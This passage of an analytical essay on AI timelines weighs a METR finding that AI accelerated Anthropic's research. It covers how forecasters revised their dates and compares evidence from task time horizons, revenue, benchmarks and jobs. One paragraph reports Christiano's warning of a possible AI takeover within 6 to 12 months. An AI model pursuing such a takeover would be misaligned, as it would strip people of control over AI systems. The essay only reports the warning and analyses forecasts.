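A very short timeline was compatible with an almost invisible acceleration of AI research in 2026. Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder by May 2028, but his forecast was about the output of software engineers, and his median forecast for coding uplift in December 2026 was only 2.7. If coding takes half of researchers' time and the rest goes no faster, that uplift makes research labour 1.46 times as productive. With equal weights for labour and computing power, progress is then only 1.2 times as fast.

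Greenblatt expected about the same. According to thezvi, he predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. That fits his earlier forecast that AI would make research engineers 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. With his weights for labour and computing, that engineering speedup would multiply the rate of progress by 1.14 if engineering is half of the work, or by 1.36 if engineering is all of the work.

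Forecasters with long timelines made no prediction as specific. Superforecasters came closest, giving an 8% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. That is a larger acceleration at a later date, and it would count whether or not AI caused it. METR's report could therefore test only the predictions of forecasters with short timelines.

### From far behind *AI 2027* to ahead of it

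In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantities such as benchmark scores were advancing at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted. If that continued, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would start the takeoff around August 2027. Uplift was much further behind, at 17% of the scenario's prediction. Yet in November, Lifland and colleagues put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario.

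The 17% is harder to reconcile with the November result than the 65%, which averages over many things unrelated to AI's help in research. In the scenario, AI made AI progress 1.25 times as fast in early 2026. If the 17% is a share of that extra speed, the real multiplier was about 1.04. To reach 1.7 ten months later, the extra speed would have had to double every two and a half months. Kokotajlo's August forecast had coding uplift doubling every five months, and at that rate the multiplier would have reached only 1.17.

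Either AI's help grew very quickly or at least one of the estimates is wrong. The February figure may be too low, because METR's developer trials probably understated how much AI helped. The November figure may be too high, because it relies on METR's tentative judgement that AI explains 80% of the acceleration.

The five-month lead also depends on how one converts the scenario's multipliers for algorithms into overall progress. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, the scenario reaches 1.7 times the normal pace in the autumn of 2026, so the real speedup was roughly on schedule. Lifland and colleagues presumably assume that faster work on algorithms adds less to overall progress, as it does in their newer model, where ideas become harder to find. Under either conversion, the real speedup was no longer behind the scenario.

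In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) made the group's largest earlier revision, moving full automation of coding several years later, largely because the group had come to expect smaller speedups before that point. Given the new finding, the speedups it expected for late 2026 now look too small. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with that forecast and reached no firm conclusion.

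### Who moved

Lifland wrote in a comment quoted by thezvi that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. His co-authors now also expect it in 2027, and the group gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. Such AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work, so the standard is at least as demanding as AGI. They name METR's report as the biggest influence on their forecasts, but not the only one.

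The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, seven months before METR published anything about Anthropic's pace. That shift of about a year and a half is similar in size to his revision in November. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported only slightly shorter timelines. Since the group's medians have moved this much within a year, they will probably change again.

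Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the findings the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She took no part in her colleagues' investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Since training compute is still growing at its old rate, and experiments need chips as well as labour, she calculates that AI must have multiplied research labour by four to nine for the overall pace of progress to double. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

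Cotra points out that an uplift of ten is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic employees report, but this is weak support because METR gives those reports little weight. She also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. If AI caused 80% of it, and half of the old pace came from training compute, the same calculation gives an uplift of about 4.5, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

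The same measured speedup can bring a forecast forward by a year or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how it is converted into research labour uplift. Kokotajlo's August formula takes coding uplift, but research labour uplift can serve as a cautious input because it is probably lower. An uplift of 10 in November 2026 then gives an Automated Coder in April 2027, and an uplift of 4.5 gives one around November 2027. On Greenblatt's weights, if AI speeds up every source of progress, a multiplier of 1.7 requires an uplift of only 2.6, and the formula gives May 2028, the date Kokotajlo already had in August.

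The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed the state of AI in three days of talks (the Hinton lectures, according to thezvi's *AI #196*) and in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In thezvi's summary, Christiano said that very rapid progress could come very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. His 6 to 12 months describes what might happen, so it is not comparable to Lifland's median.

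Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, also counts Patel among those who revised their timelines. This is notable because Patel had argued that an intelligence explosion would require AI to be widely used. But we would need a date or probability from him from both before and after the report to know how far he moved.

Mowshowitz's forecast moved little. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

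### How the new forecast reaches 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. They wrote the post quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
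| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if better software alone can sustain the feedback loop. Proponents of the bottleneck view dispute that it can.

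The first method depends least on a runaway loop. It assumes progress continues at its recent pace with no further acceleration, and still gives 2027. If that is right, a sceptic who denies that AI will speed up research any further must also explain why the recent pace would not be enough. One answer is that the pace could slow once Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI. Another is that AI's research taste may not improve as fast as its benchmark scores.

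The last method deserves the most caution. Fewer than 4% of simulations based on Kokotajlo's inputs had a multiplier of 1.7 or more, so the method relies on rare runs. In the typical run it kept, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matched a median researcher's. That is hard to reconcile with the view of OpenAI's staff, who generally thought they still had better taste than AI. If the model's structure is wrong, selecting the few runs that fit one new number will not correct it.

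The group also tried requiring a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the forecast later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than was typical of the runs that reached 1.7 by November. The forecast date therefore depends on whether AI's effect in May was nearer 1.2 or 1.5, and there is little published evidence on that.

The five methods mostly point to 2027, but several rely on figures from Anthropic, including its staff surveys and automation index, so they are not independent evidence. If Anthropic is unusual or its figures are too high, several rows of the table could be wrong for the same reason.

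### Should anyone have been surprised?

Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly after METR's report, and he argues in thezvi that other people should have changed theirs earlier. Anthropic had already published estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in its system cards, and people inside the companies had been warning that AI research was speeding up. According to Cotra, in the same week as METR's report, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock-market debut that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

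He has a point about the size of the number, since an increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's own uncertainty. Both figures also come from Anthropic's index and share most of their data, so someone who had already accepted the 1.7 should not treat the 1.9 as an independent measurement.

But outsiders had good reasons to discount what Anthropic said, such as METR's criticism of its staff survey in May. The company's errors also ran in both directions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A forecaster who took that report at face value would have underestimated the acceleration.

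METR also provided an outside judgement, which the system cards lacked, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration. That judgement could reasonably change the forecast of someone who believed the 1.7 figure but attributed it to hiring or catching up with OpenAI.

Some of the apparent jump comes from the timing of forecasts. The AI Futures Project's August forecast predates the system card for Opus 5.5, so its November revision reflects three months of news. If the group had published an update in early October, its dates would probably have moved less in response to METR's report.

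### Few replies from people with long timelines

Few forecasters with long timelines responded publicly to METR's report. The main exception is Naam, who accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but thinks much of this came from catching up with the leading companies. He also cites Imas and Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis challenges METR's estimate of 80%, though it doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

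His larger objection is about what AI can do without help. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks that take about nine. Benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His figure for OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would have predicted.

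The 80% standard makes a large difference, since OpenAI reports that agents complete nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Short tasks are also compatible with a multiplier of 1.7, because an assistant that often needs correcting can still save a lot of time. Naam's figures are harder to reconcile with going from 1.7 today to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because such a system has to finish long projects without people. If the gap between benchmarks and real work keeps growing, most of the methods in the table will give dates that are too early.

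Naam also calls it irresponsible of Anthropic to have made METR redact its most compelling evidence. The redaction also matters for the lack of replies, because a sceptic can argue about the index but cannot examine the redacted evidence for AI's share, and so has little reason to accept it.

When the AI Futures Project moved its dates later in November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during Trump's second term, and that even Kokotajlo now agreed it would probably not arrive this decade. It would be better to give neither that revision nor the 2026 reversal much weight, because a forecaster's change of mind adds little for a reader who can look at the reasons behind it. But anyone who counts the first as evidence for long timelines should count the second as evidence against them.

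### A likelihood ratio with measurement error

Someone who is unsure between a short and a long timeline should allow for two kinds of uncertainty when calculating how far METR's result should move them. Each view implies a range of likely multipliers, and METR's estimate may be wrong.

Suppose that on a given view, the logarithm of the true multiplier follows a bell curve around ln m with standard deviation s, and that measurement adds an error with standard deviation e. The probability density of measuring x is then proportional to

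exp(-(ln x - ln m)² / (2(s² + e²))) / √(s² + e²)

The likelihood ratio is this value for the short view divided by the value for the long view.

In an invented example, the short view has a median multiplier of 1.8 and an s of 0.30, which gives a 95% range of 1.0 to 3.2. The long view has a median of 1.15 and an s of 0.12, which gives a range of 0.9 to 1.5. METR measured an acceleration of 1.9. If its range of 1.3 to 3 is a 95% interval, e is about 0.21. The formula then gives 2.70 for the short view and 0.48 for the long view, a ratio of 5.6, so someone who began with even odds should now give the short view a probability of 85%.

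That result depends heavily on treating METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a 95% interval. METR made a weaker claim, that it "would not be surprised" by either value. If the range has only about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value, e doubles to 0.42, the ratio drops to 1.6, and the reader who began with even odds ends at 62%.

The 1.9 also measures Anthropic's overall pace of progress, not just the part due to AI. With METR's 80%, the multiplier is about 1.7 and the ratio is 2.4. If AI explains only half of a doubling, as someone persuaded by Imas and Garicano might think, the multiplier is 1.33 and the ratio is about 0.6, which makes the same report evidence for a long timeline.

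A third problem is that the forecasters with short timelines had not predicted 1.8. A median of 1.2 with an s of 0.20 is closer to Kokotajlo's August forecast, since it gives about a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. The last column of the table uses this version of the short view and leaves the long view unchanged.

| Measured multiplier | Error (e) | Ratio if the short view expects 1.8 | Ratio if the short view expects 1.2 |
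|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.21 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1.7 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.33 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A forecast that gave the result only a 4% chance still gains support relative to the invented long view, which gave it an even smaller chance. A result that was unlikely under both views is also a reason to suspect the measurement, which supports the larger error in the second row.

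All these ratios assume that people with long timelines expect AI to speed up AI research very little. But those who hold the breadth view may expect a large speedup and still think AGI is decades away. If their forecast has the same median (1.8) and s (0.30) as the first version of the short view, the ratio between the two is 1, whatever METR measures. If a third of people with long timelines think this way, the 5.6 in the first row falls to 2.2, and the 2.4 in the third row falls to 1.6.

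Multiplying the odds of a short timeline by about 1.5 to 2.5 seems defensible. That would move a reader who began at 50% to between 60% and 71%, and one who began at 10% to between 14% and 22%. Greenblatt had committed in advance to a factor of about 2.8 if engineers became three times as fast and AI usually completed tasks of several weeks. METR's result is less dramatic than that combination, so a somewhat smaller factor is reasonable.

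### Movement among people who already expected AGI soon

None of the forecasters who gave clear dates both before and after the report moved from a long timeline to a short one. Kokotajlo had already given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland's median for the same milestone was about 2030, which probably put AGI a little later, so his timeline was already short or, at most, medium. These forecasters were also the most likely to change their timelines and report the change, because their models use the speedup as an input and they publish regular updates.

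The measured speedup is more informative for forecasters choosing between 2027 and 2030 than for those choosing between 2030 and 2050. A forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 almost requires the feedback loop to be well under way by late 2026, but a forecast of 2030 does not. If the 2027 forecast implies a speedup of 1.8 and the 2030 forecast implies 1.2, a measured speedup of 1.9 favours the earlier date by a factor of nearly 3. If AI accounts for a speedup of only 1.7, the factor falls to 1.6.

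Suppose Lifland had given a 20% chance of this milestone by the end of 2027, which would fit a median of about 2030. Multiplying the odds by nearly 3 would raise that to about 40%, and reaching 50% would take a factor of 4. On these assumptions, METR's report accounts for much of his revision, and the rest must come from the other evidence he cites. A reader without that evidence would end up close to Mowshowitz, who thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

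## Do other observations separate the views earlier or more clearly?

METR's estimate of the speedup appeared in November 2026, and the forecasters who visibly changed their views in response already expected AGI fairly soon. Another observation might have separated short from long timelines earlier. The usual candidates are the length of task that AI can complete, the revenue of AI companies, benchmark scores and effects on jobs. Each has to meet the same four conditions as the speedup: short and long timelines predict different results, the results differ early, they can be measured, and the predictions are on record.

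### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR measures it mostly on software tasks, and people with long timelines can accept the resulting curve. In a survey from April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. So a typical panelist expects about two decades between an AI that can usually do a day's programming and AGI.

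Part of that gap comes from the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The rest comes from disagreement about the time-horizon curve. Nobody knows which time horizon amounts to full automation, and the AI Futures Project is unsure whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether horizons grow exponentially or faster.

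The table shows how much this matters in one example. It starts from the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Mythos Preview in May 2026, and counts a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

| Horizon that amounts to full automation | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | September 2029 | April 2028 | November 2027 |
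| Ten years | October 2033 | August 2030 | October 2028 |
| A hundred years | September 2035 | September 2031 | February 2029 |

After one year, the horizon would be 25 hours in the middle column and 32 hours in the last one. An observer would have to tell these apart to know whether growth was exponential or faster. METR's tests can hardly do that because they include few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to only 31.

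Past data don't show which growth curve is right either. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to METR's time horizons and three other measures, from a steady trend to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures, including METR's. But several of the accelerating curves predicted later data about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

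Someone can also expect horizon growth to slow and still expect AGI soon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, finds that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, but still treats the current rate as a sign that AGI is about three years away.

METR's tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. In February 2026, METR described even the expanded set of tasks as "now nearly saturated" and said it would need longer ones. Those are expensive to make, because somebody has to establish how long a person needs for a task that may take months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that METR may not test some new models at all.

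Even better tests would not give a single time horizon, because horizons depend on the kind of task. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about 4. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thought horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's. By these estimates, an AI with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked software tasks and three to five hours on ordinary company tasks.

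Greenblatt's explanation is that an AI can write its own tests for such software and then keep improving the program until it passes. Mistakes do little harm because the AI can find and fix them. He tried this on two projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years, and judged that the AI did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On a hard AI research task, it made at most about a week of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

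Greenblatt roughly doubled his odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, based on these observations and some strong new models. METR's report on Anthropic seems to justify a change of about the same size, but he made his eight months earlier. However, someone who holds the breadth view would already expect AI to do best on work that a computer can check, so the same finding need not change their view.

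Measuring AI's time horizon on work that is hard to check would separate the views better, since the unreliability and breadth views both predict that it will stay short. Current estimates differ widely. Greenblatt put the gap between METR's tests and company work at a factor of two or three, and did not think it was growing quickly. Naam later put the gap at a factor of more than 30, using an 80% success rate and different data.

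### Revenue

By the AI Futures Project's simple rule, the leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points AI has gained on the ECI. At Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year, revenue grows almost ninefold a year. The AI Futures Project expects growth to slow, and for now assumes five- to sevenfold a year. To estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, it guesses how much a company would earn by the time it had one.

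That guess matters less than the growth rate. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026. If its revenue grew sixfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion in early 2028 and $10 trillion in mid-2029. If revenue only doubled each year, the dates would be 2030 and the end of 2033.

Sceptics reply that revenue can grow a lot without AGI being near. An AI that is good at code and customer service could earn hundreds of billions and still be unable to do most jobs. The AI Futures Project accepts that revenue also depends on other things, such as profit margins and the share of chips used to serve customers. A company could earn more by moving chips from research to customers, which would slow its progress towards AGI.

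Anyone who extrapolates this growth also assumes what they need to show. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would exceed the output of the whole world economy in a little over three years. By then, either AI will have transformed the economy or growth will have slowed sharply, and we can't tell from the revenue so far which will happen.

Nearly everyone has nevertheless underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains less than half of the error.

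Revenue also beat forecasts in 2026. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic was ahead of that by a factor of 1.7. Yet in July, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

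High revenue counts against the idea that AI is too unreliable to be worth paying for. It is weaker evidence for a short timeline than it looks, because people with short timelines had not predicted it either.

### Benchmark scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the panel's forecasts from late 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them, but the forecast was still about five years too slow.

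Horizons followed the same pattern. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR published its figure of just over 3 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Todd, who is on the panel and more optimistic than most of its members, forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

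It is hard to say whether such misses moved the panel's AGI dates, because the institute gives no earlier median to compare with 2050. It did ask twice how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The answers moved slightly in the expected direction over nine months. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

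The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, so the 2050 date could be later than the arrival of AGI itself. Readers had already criticised how the institute interpreted another question about what panelists would conclude, and it revised *Introducing LEAP* in response.

AI researchers have changed their forecasts more visibly. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers a later round of the large survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2047 in 2023 to 2042 in December 2024. But according to Todd, the same researchers didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until around 2054. A machine that outperformed people at every task by 2042 should be able to solve that problem by then, so neither date looks very carefully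 considered. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it.

If benchmarks separated the views, one side should have forecast the scores more accurately. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher scores. Those who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This is a limited test because 90% of all respondents expected them by 2040, so few had very long timelines.

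The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the survey's median forecasts for benchmarks were about right and that its median for human-level machines was 2030. The accurate benchmark forecasts don't confirm the 2030 forecast. As Epoch AI points out, someone can have a long timeline because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work, which is where Erdil differs from Lifland.

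Progress on benchmarks has accelerated mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that allows an AI only five attempts and no outside tools, although the data cover only a short period.

This problem also affects the measured speedup of AI research, because METR's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on the company's own benchmark index. METR also gives evidence about what caused the acceleration, which scores alone cannot provide.

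### Jobs and adoption

In the long run, employment should separate the views clearly. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work in 2030, employers will eventually need far fewer people for it, whereas on a long timeline most office jobs could still exist in 2040. But neither view requires large effects on employment soon.

On the short view, other employers might change little until after AI research is automated, because the feedback loop needs only a few AI companies to use AI well. On the long view, the wider economy changes slowly because AI remains unreliable or because firms take years to reorganise. Todd expected AGI fairly soon, but also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. So far it has, as he and most other forecasters expected.

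Even a rapid spread of AI would be hard to see in economic statistics. According to Todd, AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, whereas most forecasters had expected 4%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the institute's experts expect AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. If AI makes that work 1.5 times as fast, the time saved would rise from about 2% of all work to 6% over five years. That is less than one percentage point a year, which an ordinary boom or recession could hide.

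Hiring does not separate the views any more clearly. The median expert on the panel expects people with at most a year of experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, down from 15% in 2023. Some panelists attribute the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, so a share that stays at 7% would fit both explanations.

Public concern about technology has also been lower than forecast. The forecasters in the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

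Many predictions can be checked later, such as the forecasts for the American economy collected in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). But some expected effects are very distant. In one survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when machines could do every occupation was 2098, 56 years after their date for machines that outperform people at every task. The survey's organisers cannot fully explain the difference.

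### How the five observations compare

Other signals came earlier than the speedup of AI research. Revenue had passed the level projected in *AI 2027* by September 2026, and Greenblatt changed his forecast in the spring because of what AI could do on large software projects. But many forecasts of short timelines depend directly on the speedup, so a low value sustained through 2027 would damage them, while slow revenue growth or an unsolved benchmark would be easier to explain away. Even so, Lifland and colleagues had not expected such a clear signal by this date. None of the five observations fully meets all four conditions.

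| Observation | Do the views predict different values? | Does the difference appear early? | Can somebody measure it? | Are predictions on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup of AI research | Partly: forecasts based on the feedback loop need a large one, but the breadth view allows it too | Partly: even Kokotajlo's August forecast implied a multiplier of only about 1.2 by December 2026 | Partly: METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration was 1.3 to 3, and some of the key evidence is secret | Partly: forecasters with short timelines gave sizes and dates, but those with long timelines gave very few |
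| Time horizons | Partly: both views accept today's curve but disagree about its later shape and what it means | No: exponential and faster growth may differ by only a few hours after a year | Partly: METR's method is public, but its tasks are nearly saturated | Yes: the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave lengths and dates |
| Revenue | Partly: both expect growth, but the long view expects it to slow well before AI can do most jobs | No: the slowdown could be years away on either view | Yes: the figures are in dollars and appear several times a year | Yes: *AI 2027* and the superforecasters both gave amounts |
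| Benchmark scores | Barely: short views predict somewhat higher scores, but long views can accept them | No: models often master a test before the views diverge | Yes: outsiders can test any released model | Yes: hundreds of people forecast scores for 2025 |
| Jobs and adoption | Yes, eventually: AGI could replace most office work, while slow progress would leave much of it in place | No: both views expect modest effects at first | Partly: statistics exist, but AI's effect is hard to separate from the business cycle | Yes: experts have forecast hiring and AI's share of work hours |
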